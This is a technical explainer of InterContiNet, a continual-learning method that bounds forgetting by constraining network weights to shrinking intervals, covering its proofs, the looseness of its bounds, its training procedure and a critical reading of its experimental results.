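# InterContiNet: continual learning with guarantees from interval constraints on weights

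## Catastrophic forgetting and the case for a guarantee

InterContiNet, short for Interval Continual Learning, is a method for training a neural network on a series of tasks while guaranteeing a provable minimum accuracy on the tasks it has already learned. It gives each weight (an adjustable number in the network) an interval of permitted values, which can only shrink from task to task. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022. Maciej Wołczyk and Karol Piczak contributed equally to the paper, and their coauthors were Bartosz Wójcik, Łukasz Pustelnik, Paweł Morawiecki, Jacek Tabor, Tomasz Trzciński and Przemysław Spurek. The group worked at Jagiellonian University, the Polish Academy of Sciences, Warsaw University of Technology and the company Tooploox.

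### Forgetting and how researchers test for it

A neural network usually trains on all its data together, in shuffled order. In continual learning, one model learns a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. Old data may be too sensitive or too expensive to keep, as Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe point out in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* (2020), and retraining a large model whenever new data arrive may take too much computation.

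Each training step moves a network's weights in whatever direction lowers the error on the current data. Earlier tasks depend on the same weights, but the calculation doesn't include the error on those tasks. After enough steps, accuracy on them can drop sharply, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps training while in use. It learns to drive in snow over the winter, but months of training on dry roads then change the weights that snow driving depends on. A method that forgets little on average isn't very reassuring here, because someone has to know before the next snowfall how badly the car could drive. The car is only motivation, and the experiments use small images, but the example shows why one might want a bound as well as a good benchmark score. The survey *Continual Learning* (2023) makes a similar argument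 that trustworthy deployment calls for certified models and that certification needs theory.

The standard toy problem uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A network that trains on all ten digits together makes almost no mistakes, according to *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*. The problem becomes hard when researchers split the digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and present the pairs one after another. How hard depends on what the network has to answer at the end. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three scenarios, which are easiest to see with a test image of a 2:

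- In task-incremental learning, the network receives the image together with the name of the task. It knows that the image comes from the pair 2 and 3, and only has to choose between them.
- In domain-incremental learning, the network receives the image alone, and the set of labels is the same for every task. Here the labels are "first of its pair" and "second of its pair", which amounts to telling even digits from odd ones.
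- In class-incremental learning, the network again receives the image alone, but it has to pick one of all ten digits. It must tell a 2 from a 7 although no training task ever contained both.

Van de Ven and colleagues list driving in different weather as an example of domain-incremental learning, so the car in the snow falls into that category. Nobody tells the car which task it is performing, and this will matter for the choice of method.

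The three scenarios still organise most experiments, but they don't account for how finely the training data is divided into tasks. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a smooth path. They divided the same path into fewer or more tasks while holding the total computation constant. This change alone affected which parts of the path the trained network retained. Split MNIST's five pairs of digits are one such division, so the forgetting measured on it depends on the division as well as the method.

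### What the methods of 2022 promised

When InterContiNet appeared, researchers had several families of methods against forgetting. They work in different ways, but here it is more useful to compare what each could guarantee about an old task.

The methods closest to InterContiNet penalize changes to important weights. The best known is Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC). After a task, it estimates the importance Fₖ of each weight k using the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. On the next task, it adds a term proportional to Σₖ Fₖ(wₖ − vₖ)² to the loss, where wₖ is the weight's current value and vₖ is its value after the old task. Synaptic Intelligence computes importance from the whole course of training, and Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) computes it from how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. All these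 penalties are soft, meaning that a weight still moves if the gain on the new task exceeds the penalty, so these methods don't limit how much accuracy the network can lose on old tasks.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the network's outputs. It runs the old network on the new task's data, records the outputs, and trains the new network to stay close to them, a technique called distillation. This requires no old data, but it compares the two networks only on new inputs. A car trained this way on summer roads would keep its old responses to those roads, but the method doesn't guarantee that it would keep its responses to snow.

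Replay mixes old data into the new training, using either stored examples or imitations from a generative model. It has been very successful in practice, but anything it ensures holds only for the examples it replays. Some applications, such as those involving private medical data, don't allow examples to be stored at all.

The remaining family of methods gives each task its own parameters, and it could already rule out forgetting in 2022. Progressive Networks add a new branch for each task. PackNet prunes the network after a task, freezes the weights that survive, and trains the freed ones on the next task. Later training leaves the frozen weights alone, so performance on the old task cannot change. Both methods must be told at test time which branch or subset of weights to use. Task-incremental learning provides that information, but there, as van de Ven and colleagues remark, one could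 train a separate network per task and have no forgetting. The car isn't told which task it faces, so these methods do not help it.

Some earlier methods worked without being told which task they were performing, but the only ones that guaranteed against forgetting needed this information. InterContiNet aims to provide a guarantee without it.

### The strict goal and why it is hard

What would it mean not to forget? Write L(m, θ) for the average loss on the data of task m when the network has weights θ. The loss here is cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Let θₘ be the weights immediately after training on task m. Wołczyk and colleagues, following a formulation by Chaudhry and colleagues from 2019, state the goal for task j as:

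minimise L(j, θ), subject to L(m, θ) ≤ L(m, θₘ) for every earlier task m < j.

The goal is to learn the new task as well as possible without raising the loss on any earlier one. This is difficult because computing the loss L(m, θ) on task m requires that task's data, which are usually gone. EWC and its relatives turn the constraint into a penalty. A-GEM, a replay method, keeps it as a constraint but checks it only on stored samples. InterContiNet also keeps a hard constraint, but a looser one that lets the loss on an old task rise up to a bound, which the method computes while the data are still available.

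Missing data are only part of the problem. Knoblauch and colleagues asked how hard the task would be for any algorithm whatever, and their definitions are worth having because InterContiNet builds on them. They describe a continual learning algorithm as two functions. The first computes the new weights from the old weights, the information carried over from earlier tasks and the current task's data. The second then updates the carried information, using the new weights, the old information and the same data. A criterion C then decides whether given weights have retained a task (C = 1) or forgotten it (C = 0). The choice of criterion is free; an upper limit on the average loss would do. All weights that pass on task t form a set, SATₜ. An algorithm is optimal if, for every permitted sequence of tasks, its weights after task t lie in the overlap of SAT₁, SAT₂ and so on up to SATₜ. (The definition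 also demands that it treat two tasks with the same SAT set alike.)

Their example is a linear model that must predict every data point to within a tolerance ε. The smallest version has a single weight θ and predicts y = θx. Let ε be 0.5. If task 1 consists of the point x = 1, y = 2, then any θ from 1.5 to 2.5 passes. If task 2 consists of x = 2, y = 3, then θ must lie between 1.25 and 1.75. An optimal learner must end with θ in the overlap, from 1.5 to 1.75. With more weights, each data point contributes two linear inequalities, and the passing weights form a polytope, a region with flat faces.

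Knoblauch and colleagues derive two results from this set-up, the first of which concerns computing time. An optimal algorithm must find a point in the overlap of such sets, which is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. They prove that this decision problem is NP-hard if the possible SAT sets include all polytopes, or all tropical hypersurfaces (sets of points where at least two of several linear functions tie for the smallest value). NP-hard means that a fast algorithm for the problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist.

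The polytope half of this theorem is not well supported. It relies on Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, whose hardness results concern listing the corners or faces of an intersection when at least one of the polytopes is given as a list of corners. The linear example is an easy case because its polytopes are given as inequalities. Intersecting them means joining the lists of inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size) whether the joint list has a solution.

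The tropical half has better support. In *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry*, Theobald proves that deciding whether a collection of tropical hypersurfaces has a common point is NP-complete when the number of hypersurfaces can grow, and polynomial when that number is fixed. So hardness still holds in general. But Knoblauch and colleagues extend it to neural networks by arguing that a network's SAT sets are at least as hard to intersect as polytopes, and that argument now supports the extension less strongly than it seemed to.

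Wołczyk and colleagues are inconsistent about polytopes. In their ICML slides they repeat that the problem is NP-hard even for polytopes, but in their paper they say that convex polytopes would solve the intersection problem, and reject them because the optimisation would remain intractable. Either way, the good weights of a real network form an irregular region that nobody can write down, which is enough to motivate a simpler shape. InterContiNet replaces the region with a weight box, which Wołczyk and colleagues claim makes the NP-hard problem solvable in polynomial time.

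Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal continual learning algorithm needs what they call perfect memory. Suppose that the learner in the one-weight example keeps only the value θ = 1.6 after two tasks, and that a third task accepts only values from 1.7 to 1.95. A weight of 1.72 would pass all three tasks, but 1.9 would fail the second. The learner cannot tell which value is safe because it did not keep the interval of values that pass the first two tasks. An algorithm with perfect memory can reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent weights that passes all tasks so far. Weights are equivalent if no permitted task can separate them. Knoblauch and colleagues take this requirement to explain why replay tends to beat penalties. Replay stores an approximation of the old tasks, while a penalty relies on a usually poor guess about the shape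 of the overlap.

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) shows that a learner that goes through k tasks once needs memory proportional to k in the worst case, even if a single rule fits all the tasks. A single-pass method with fixed memory must therefore fail on some long sequences, either by forgetting earlier tasks or by failing to learn new ones. Repeated passes over the tasks sharply reduce the memory needed.

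These are worst cases, and assumptions about the tasks can soften them. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) assume that at least one setting of the weights is optimal for all the tasks at once. Their ideal learner keeps the entire set of optimal weights, narrows it with each task, and never forgets. They present this as an answer to van de Ven and colleagues, who had written that forgetting cannot be prevented by design in domain-incremental learning. The answer holds only in principle, because Peng and colleagues say that their learner cannot be built at present, as computing the full set of optimal weights is already too hard for one task. InterContiNet also keeps a set of weights that shrinks with each task, but it uses a set simple enough to store.

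### Calculating with intervals

A weight box is of use only if one can work out what the network does everywhere inside it. Trying out all the weights is impossible, as even a tiny interval contains infinitely many values. Interval arithmetic gets around this by calculating with the end points. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the rules are:

- addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- multiplication: [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.

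Multiplying two intervals requires all four products of their endpoints because endpoints can be negative. For [1, 2] × [−1, 3], the products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the result is [−2, 6].

For example, an artificial neuron might have inputs 2 and 3, with its first weight in [0.4, 0.6] and its second in [−0.3, −0.1]. The first product of input and weight then lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the second in [−0.9, −0.3], so their sum lies in [−0.1, 0.9] for any weights chosen from the two intervals. With the weights at the centres of their intervals, 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4.

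The result of such a calculation always contains every possible value, but it may contain impossible ones too. If x lies in [0, 1], x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. The same happens in a network with several layers, where one early weight influences the output along many paths, so the computed bounds on the output are valid but may be wider than necessary.

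The rules had been applied to neural networks before 2022. Gowal and colleagues (2018) used them to study perturbed inputs. They represented small shifts in each pixel of an image as an interval and passed the intervals through the network. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, no shift within those intervals can change the network's answer. Wicker and colleagues (2020) put intervals on the weights as well, in Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They used the intervals to bound the probability of unsafe outputs. In both papers, the intervals represent uncertainty about inputs or weights. In InterContiNet, the input is exact, and each weight's interval limits how far later training may move it.

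## The proof and what it guarantees

After training on task k, a box Bₖ of allowed weights remains. InterContiNet keeps all later training inside this box, so each box lies within the one before it, and the weights after task 50 still lie in B₁. An upper limit on the task 1 loss that is computed while the task 1 data are still available, and that holds for all weights in B₁, will therefore still hold after any later tasks. A change of variables in the training procedure enforces the nesting, so the proof only has to establish a limit on the loss over a single box.

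### Passing intervals through the network

A linear layer computes weighted sums. In the first layer the inputs are exact numbers and only the weights have intervals. If weight i has centre wᵢ and radius rᵢ, and its input is xᵢ, the sum has centre Σ wᵢxᵢ and radius Σ rᵢ|xᵢ|. (A bias, the constant that many layers add to the sum, contributes its own centre and radius.)

From the second layer on, the inputs are intervals too. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses a quick formula to multiply them by the weight intervals. A weight with centre a and radius r, times an input with centre b and radius s, gives an interval with centre ab and radius |a|s + r|b| + rs. For [1, 2] × [−1, 3] this gives [−3, 6], a little wider than the exact [−2, 6]. In the radius, |a|s is uncertainty inherited from the previous layer, r|b| comes from the new weight, and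 rs comes from the two together.

Between the linear layers, the network applies an activation function to each value. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because ReLU never decreases, applying it to the two end points of an interval gives the end points of the output interval. For example, [−0.1, 0.9] becomes [0, 0.9]. The same holds for tanh and sigmoid. If a function falls before it rises, checking the end points may not be enough, since its lowest value may lie between them.

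At the end of the network, this calculation produces one interval for each logit, the raw score of a class before the network converts scores into probabilities. Any weights in the box produce logits within these intervals.

### The worst case for one example

Let t be the logit of the true class and zᵢ the logits of the other classes. The cross-entropy loss on the example is

loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − t)).

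The loss falls when t rises and grows when any zᵢ rises. Among all logits within the intervals, it is therefore highest when the true class has the lower end of its interval and every other class has the upper end. Theorem 3.1 of *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* states that the loss at these worst-case logits is at least as large as the loss for any weights in the box. This holds because the logits that the network can produce are a subset of those in the intervals, and the maximum loss over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. The same argument works for any method of enclosing the logits, so a tighter method than interval arithmetic would give a better bound.

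A network with a single layer and two classes is enough to see the numbers. Let the input be (1, 2), with weights (0.8, 0.5) for the true class and (0.2, 0.1) for the other. At the centres, the logits are 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 and 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If every weight has radius 0.1, each logit has radius 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, which gives the intervals [1.5, 2.1] and [0.1, 0.7]. The true class scores at least 1.5 and the other at most 0.7, so no weights in the box can change the answer. The example is then certified. Other radii give these results:

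| Radius of every weight | True class | Other class | Worst-case loss | Certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.22 | yes |
| 0.05 | [1.65, 1.95] | [0.25, 0.55] | 0.29 | yes |
| 0.1 | [1.5, 2.1] | [0.1, 0.7] | 0.37 | yes |
| 0.25 | [1.05, 2.55] | [−0.35, 1.15] | 0.74 | no |

The gap of 1.4 between the central logits shrinks by six times the radius, so certification fails once the radius exceeds 1.4/6, or about 0.233. The bound is exact in this example because the weights (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2) lie in the box of radius 0.1 and produce the worst-case logits 1.5 and 0.7.

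### From one example to all later tasks

The worst-case loss of task k over a box B, written L̂(k, B), is the average of the worst-case losses of the task's examples. It can be higher than the task loss of any single network in B, because each example may have its worst case at different weights.

For instance, take one weight w in [−1, 1], a true-class logit of wx and a fixed logit of 0 for the other class. Suppose the task has two inputs, x = 1 and x = −1. The loss is highest at w = −1 for the first input and at w = 1 for the second, so the average of the two worst cases is 1.31, but no single weight has an average loss above 0.81. The accuracy bound is proportionally looser, since neither example is certified although every weight except 0 classifies one of them correctly.

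For a later task j, the guarantee is this chain:

max of L(k, θ) over θ in Bⱼ ≤ max of L(k, θ) over θ in Bₖ ≤ L̂(k, Bₖ).

The first inequality holds because Bⱼ lies inside Bₖ, so any bad weights in Bⱼ are also in Bₖ. The second follows from averaging Theorem 3.1 over the task. The right-hand side depends only on task k's data and the box at the end of that task, so one can compute it then and delete the data.

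Theorem 3.2 is supposed to express this, but in the preprint its second inequality is reversed. It reads L̂(k, Bⱼ) ≥ max over Bⱼ ≥ max over Bₖ, which would mean that shrinking the box can never lower the highest loss in it. In the single-layer example, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 would then require 0.29 to be at least 0.37. The error does not affect the method. Wołczyk and colleagues give the correct direction in the passage that introduces the nested regions, and their ICML slides state that the loss cannot exceed the bound while training stays in the box. The printed chain also starts from a quantity that is impractical to use, because computing L̂(k, Bⱼ) during task j would require the old data.

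The same reasoning applies to accuracy. A task's worst-case accuracy is the share of its examples that are certified, and no later weights can bring accuracy on the task's examples below this certified floor. This is slightly stronger than a limit on an average, because each certified example keeps its correct answer. If later tasks shrink the box further, the true minimum can rise but not fall, though nobody can compute by how much without the old data.

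### Why the bounds are loose

The single-layer example was exact because no weight affected both logits. In a deeper network, the logits share hidden values. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0.5, 1.5] and the two logits are h and 0.8h. The first is always larger, by at least 0.1. Interval arithmetic computes [0.5, 1.5] for the first and [0.4, 1.2] for the second, and fails to certify the example because the first logit's lower bound, 0.5, is below the second's upper bound, 1.2. These bounds can't occur together, since the first requires h = 0.5 and the second requires h = 1.5. To certify the example with the same centre, training would have to shrink the radius of h from 0.5 to below about 0.11, although every value in the original interval was safe.

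This is the dependency problem that makes x − x come out as [−1, 1]. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes it from the wrapping effect, the accuracy lost when a box replaces a set of some other shape. In a network, wrapping error compounds from layer to layer.

Two hidden values that each lie in [−1, 1] fill a square. A layer that rotates the pair by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond whose corners reach √2, about 1.41, along each axis. Interval arithmetic stores only the range of each value, so it represents the diamond as a larger square around it, including corners that no input can produce. A second 45-degree rotation returns the true set to the original square, with values up to 1, but the computed range extends to 2. After ten such layers in total, the true values still reach only 1, while the computed range extends to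 32.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that the bounds grow exponentially in this way compared with the best possible ones, even in linear networks whose layers preserve all distances. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines tightness as the radius of the best possible box divided by the radius of the computed one. A tightness of 1 means exact bounds, and the ten rotations have a tightness of 1/32. Networks with no negative weights reach 1 because nothing in them can cancel. Otherwise, exact bounds severely restrict the weights. If two linear layers have a combined d × d weight matrix, one can choose only 2d − 1 of its d² signs freely, or 799 of 160,000 when d = 400.

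These results concern intervals on the inputs of a network with fixed weights. InterContiNet starts from exact inputs, but its first layer already produces intervals, and each further layer widens them and adds the uncertainty of its own weights. An interval on an early weight therefore tends to reduce certified accuracy more than an equally wide one near the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep enough network can become effectively frozen, with almost no room to change for later tasks. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025), coauthored by Tabor and Spurek, who also worked on InterContiNet, takes a similar view. It describes bounds from interval propagation through deep networks as excessively loose and avoids end-to-end propagation for that reason.

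The guarantee holds even when the bounds are loose, but loose bounds force the boxes to be smaller than safety requires, which leaves less plasticity for the next task.

### How much forgetting the theorem permits

The theorems guarantee less than the "full resilience against forgetting" claimed in the published abstract. The strict goal was that the loss on an old task should never rise above its value at the end of that task. In the single-layer example, later training can raise the loss from 0.22 to 0.37 while the weights stay inside the box, so the guarantee can hold even though the strict goal fails. The gap can be larger for accuracy. If a network classifies 98% of a task's examples correctly but only 80% are certified, its accuracy can fall to 80% without violating the theorem.

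Wołczyk and colleagues are more careful when they discuss limitations. They correctly write that the worst solution in the permitted region will not get worse, but that accuracy at the centres, where the network actually runs, can still vary a lot above that lower bound. EWC and the other soft penalties don't provide a known lower bound, and for the self-driving car, someone could at least check it before the next winter. How useful the bound is depends on how high training can keep it.

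### The polynomial-time claim

The abstract's claim of polynomial time is formally based on Theorem B.5 in the appendix, which adapts the linear example of Knoblauch and colleagues to neural networks.

The theorem assumes that for every example i of a task, there is a weight box Wᵢ in which all weights predict that example to within a tolerance ε. It then changes the criterion for having retained the task, so that weights pass only if they meet the tolerance on every example and also lie in every Wᵢ. The conclusion is that all weights in the intersection of the boxes pass. This is true almost by definition, since those weights lie in every box and, by assumption, meet the tolerance on every example.

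Computing the intersection itself takes little compute. For each weight, it requires finding the largest lower end and the smallest upper end, so the work grows in proportion to the number of weights times the number of boxes. In the earlier example with a single weight, this gives [1.5, 1.75]. If a further interval were [2, 2.2], the largest lower end would be 2 and the smallest upper end 1.75, so the intersection would be empty. Theorem B.5 does not rule this out. The theorem also intersects boxes for the examples of one task, although its closing lines refer to boxes from all tasks. Extending it to several tasks is easy, but the intersection could still be empty.

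Tasks can be compatible even when their boxes don't intersect. Suppose task 1 accepts any two weights that differ by at most 0.5, and the method chooses the box where both lie between 0 and 0.5. Task 2 accepts any pair whose first weight is at least 2. The pair (2, 2) satisfies both tasks but lies outside the box. Intersecting boxes therefore doesn't determine whether the full regions of acceptable weights overlap, which is the problem Knoblauch and colleagues proved hard.

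InterContiNet never ends up with an empty box, because it trains each task inside the previous box instead of intersecting boxes found separately. But the previous box may contain no weights that do well on the new task, or gradient descent may fail to find any that do. So the method replaces the NP-hard problem with a narrower one that it can attempt in reasonable time, without any assurance of success. The authors' slides describe this more modestly than the abstract, as "a simpler setting with additional assumptions".

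### Limits that the authors state

The proof requires every quantity that can change the output to have an interval. Batch normalisation, a very common type of layer, breaks this requirement. It rescales activations by their mean and variance, and at test time it uses running averages collected during training. Later tasks change those averages unpredictably, so the weight intervals no longer limit the output. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore exclude such layers. For future work, they suggest either using layer or group normalisation, which calculate their statistics from each example, or freezing the running averages after the first task.

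They also concede that hard constraints could shrink the box to zero volume over very long sequences of tasks or in very deep networks, and that someone could construct a malicious dataset that ends learning or causes arbitrarily large forgetting. They don't describe the construction. A task that only a tiny part of the current box can satisfy would end learning, since certifying it would leave the next task almost no room. Arbitrarily large forgetting is consistent with the theorem, which only limits the loss to L̂(k, Bₖ), and that bound can be enormous. If the bound for an old task is weak, a malicious later task can drive the weights towards the worst corner of the box, though it cannot push accuracy on the certified data below the floor.

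The most important limit in practice is that the bound holds only for the training data. A certificate for 90% of the training images does not mean that 90% of new images will keep their correct answers, because training fitted both the weights and the box to the training images. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge this but offer no correction.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues supply one. They compute the certificate on a held-out sample, which played no part in training, and subtract a margin for the luck of the draw. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin as

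√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of held-out examples and β the accepted probability of error. With 2,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605/4,000), or about 3.4 percentage points. If 90% of the held-out examples are certified, accuracy on new examples from the same source will stay at or above 86.6%, with 99% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The more general Chebyshev inequality, which they give for quantities with finite variance, would cost up to 11.2 points in the same situation.

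This correction suits weight boxes well because a certificate covers every set of weights in the box. A single calculation at the end of a task remains valid for all later updates, with no need to repeat the test after each one. With five tasks, each at 99% confidence, all five floors hold together with at least 95% confidence.

However, the sample must be independent of the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state this condition in their derivation, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train and then to search for the box. Taken literally, that procedure does not meet the condition, and a valid floor would need a final check on fresh data. Even then, Hoeffding's inequality covers only new examples from the same distribution, so a floor computed from one winter's driving would not automatically apply to a region with different roads and heavier snow.

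## The training procedure and the authors' experiments

The guarantee holds for any box, however training arrives at it, but a useful box needs good weights at its centre and a high certified lower bound on accuracy. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* therefore splits the training of each task into two phases. The centre phase trains the network in the ordinary way. The radius phase then freezes the centres and narrows the intervals until enough of the training examples are certified.

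### The centre phase

Ordinary gradient descent would soon move weights out of their old intervals. InterContiNet therefore trains two other numbers for each weight, μ and ν, and computes the centre and radius from them. If the old interval has centre w′ and radius r′, the new centre w and radius r (Equation 5 in the paper) are:

w = w′ + tanh(μ) · r′

r = σ(ν) · min(w′ + r′ − w, w − (w′ − r′))

Since tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, the new centre stays inside the old interval whatever μ is. The minimum in the second line is the distance from the new centre to the nearer end of the old interval. The sigmoid σ multiplies this distance by a number between 0 and 1, so the whole new interval stays inside the old one.

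If the old interval is 0.8 ± 0.1 and the new task moves the centre to 0.85, the centre is only 0.05 from the upper end, 0.9. The new radius is therefore at most 0.05, and the new interval at most [0.8, 0.9]. Later tasks can't use the values between 0.7 and 0.8, even if those values would have worked for both tasks. Because the intervals are symmetric, every move of a centre reduces the maximum radius in this way. If a weight's centre moves by half its current radius on each task, its radius after 20 tasks is at most a millionth of the original, before counting any reduction in the radius phase.

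Narrow intervals also slow learning. Both the effect of μ on the weight and the gradient with respect to μ are proportional to r′. Near the middle of the interval, a training step therefore moves the weight r′² times as far as it would in ordinary training with the same learning rate (the factor that scales each step). Reducing the radius to a tenth makes the weight learn about 100 times more slowly.

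During this phase, gradient descent changes only μ and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the centres. The worst-case loss plays no part yet.

### The radius phase

The radii start at almost the largest size that fits. The authors reset ν to 5 after each task, and σ(5) is 0.993. Gradient descent then changes only ν and minimises the worst-case loss L̂. Left to run, it would shrink every radius towards zero and leave the next task no room, so the accuracy threshold, acc_thresh, decides when to stop:

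worst-case accuracy ≥ acc_thresh × accuracy at the centres,

with both accuracies taken on the current task's training data. If the network classifies 98% of the examples correctly and the threshold is 0.9, the radii shrink until the network certifies 88.2% of them. The first task has no old interval to fit into, so its starting radius is a separate setting.

This test only estimates the worst-case accuracy, because the method saves time by using running averages over the last few batches, which are small groups of examples processed together (128 images in the MNIST experiments). If the average covered five batches, or 640 images, a true worst-case accuracy of 80% would come with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Training also stops the first time the average reaches the threshold, so a chance high reading can end it early. The older batches pull the average down, however, because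 they date from when the intervals were wider. The loop also ends after a maximum number of epochs (passes through the data), even if it hasn't reached the threshold.

One full pass over the training data at the end would replace the estimate with a certificate. This would take about 94 batches for a Split MNIST task, which has about 12,000 images. The published algorithm doesn't include such a pass and returns the centres and radii when the loop ends. The README in the *InterContiNet* repository, from the authors' machine learning group, GMUM, doesn't mention one either; the training logic is in `intervalnet/strategy.py`. So the thresholds in the published experiments are the floors that training aimed for, and the floors it reached may be different.

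### The tests and the scores

Wołczyk and colleagues used MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes). They divided each of the first three datasets into five tasks of two classes and ran all three scenarios on each dataset. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and ran only the task-incremental scenario. For MNIST and FashionMNIST they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units. For the CIFAR datasets they used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, because it has no batch normalisation. They averaged the results over five runs, or three for CIFAR-100.

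The authors compared InterContiNet with EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, MAS, LwF, an L2 penalty that treats all weights as equally important, and training with no protection against forgetting, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They left out replay, which needs old data, and PackNet and Progressive Networks, which need the task's identity. But task-incremental tests provide that identity, so PackNet and Progressive Networks would have been the natural comparison there.

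The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over all five tasks at the end of the sequence. "Joint" is a network trained on all the tasks together.

| Test | InterContiNet | SGD | EWC | MAS | LwF | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, task | 98.93 | 96.27 | 97.01 | 96.52 | 97.03 | 99.74 |
| MNIST, domain | 77.77 | 64.58 | 76.90 | 84.41 | 82.76 | 99.03 |
| MNIST, class | 40.73 | 19.01 | 18.90 | 17.38 | 49.37 | 98.49 |
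| FashionMNIST, task | 98.37 | 92.22 | 97.53 | 97.43 | 98.10 | 97.98 |
| FashionMNIST, domain | 92.65 | 82.77 | 92.12 | 91.74 | 88.63 | 96.39 |
| FashionMNIST, class | 35.11 | 19.91 | 19.90 | 10.00 | 39.51 | 82.54 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 72.64 | 64.74 | 67.33 | 66.20 | 93.03 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 69.48 | 69.22 | 70.26 | 72.54 | 76.97 | 90.54 |
| CIFAR-10, class | 19.07 | 15.56 | 11.83 | 11.79 | 13.89 | 82.72 |

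InterContiNet did best in the task-incremental scenario, where it came first on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Each task in that scenario has its own output layer, which the method does not constrain to intervals, and the authors suspect that this helps. But SGD alone already reached 96.27% on MNIST, so there was little forgetting to prevent. On CIFAR-10, InterContiNet beat SGD by 8 percentage points and trailed LwF by 20. LwF almost matched joint training on that dataset, which the authors give as a reason to study penalties on a network's outputs in future work.

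InterContiNet's scores are weaker in the domain-incremental setting, which includes the self-driving car example from the introduction. On MNIST, it scores about the same as EWC and well below MAS. On FashionMNIST, it ties with the L2 penalty at 92.65%. On CIFAR-10, it leads SGD by 0.26 points, much less than the standard deviation of 1.36 between its own runs.

In the class-incremental setting, a network that solves one of the five tasks perfectly and fails the rest scores 20%. On MNIST, SGD and EWC score just below that, as one would expect from a network that remembers only the last pair of digits. InterContiNet scores twice as high, and LwF higher still. The authors attribute these results partly to the set-up, in which the network has all ten outputs from the start. They think this helps LwF and InterContiNet more than the other methods. On CIFAR-10, InterContiNet scores highest among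 the continual learning methods tested, but its score of 19.07% is still below 20%.

The small leads are weak evidence because the tuning was uneven. The authors tuned InterContiNet's two learning rates and its threshold separately for each dataset and scenario. For each competing method, they list a single setting, with a fixed learning rate, for both MNIST-style datasets and all three scenarios. MAS scored exactly 10.00% on class-incremental FashionMNIST in every run, which is the score a network gets by giving every image the same label. A better setting might have prevented this.

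### What the reported runs guaranteed

None of these scores is a guarantee. The floors depend on the thresholds, which the paper lists in its appendix. The floor is the threshold times the training accuracy, so it can't exceed the threshold itself. That gives the highest floor that each run could have aimed for:

| Test | Threshold | Highest possible floor | Guessing | Learning rate for radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
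| MNIST, task | 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 100 |
| MNIST, domain | 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 1,000 |
| MNIST, class | 0.8 | 80% | 10% | 1 |
| FashionMNIST, task | 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 100 |
| FashionMNIST, domain | 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| FashionMNIST, class | 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, task | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain | 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10, class | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10⁻²⁰ |
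| CIFAR-100, task | 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 100 |

The guaranteed accuracy floors are meaningful on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on CIFAR they are no better than guessing, and mostly far worse. With a floor of 10% on a choice between two classes, the network could still be wrong nine times out of ten. Wołczyk and colleagues conclude from CIFAR-10 that InterContiNet performs like other methods of its family while providing guarantees, but these guarantees are only formal and too weak for anyone to rely on.

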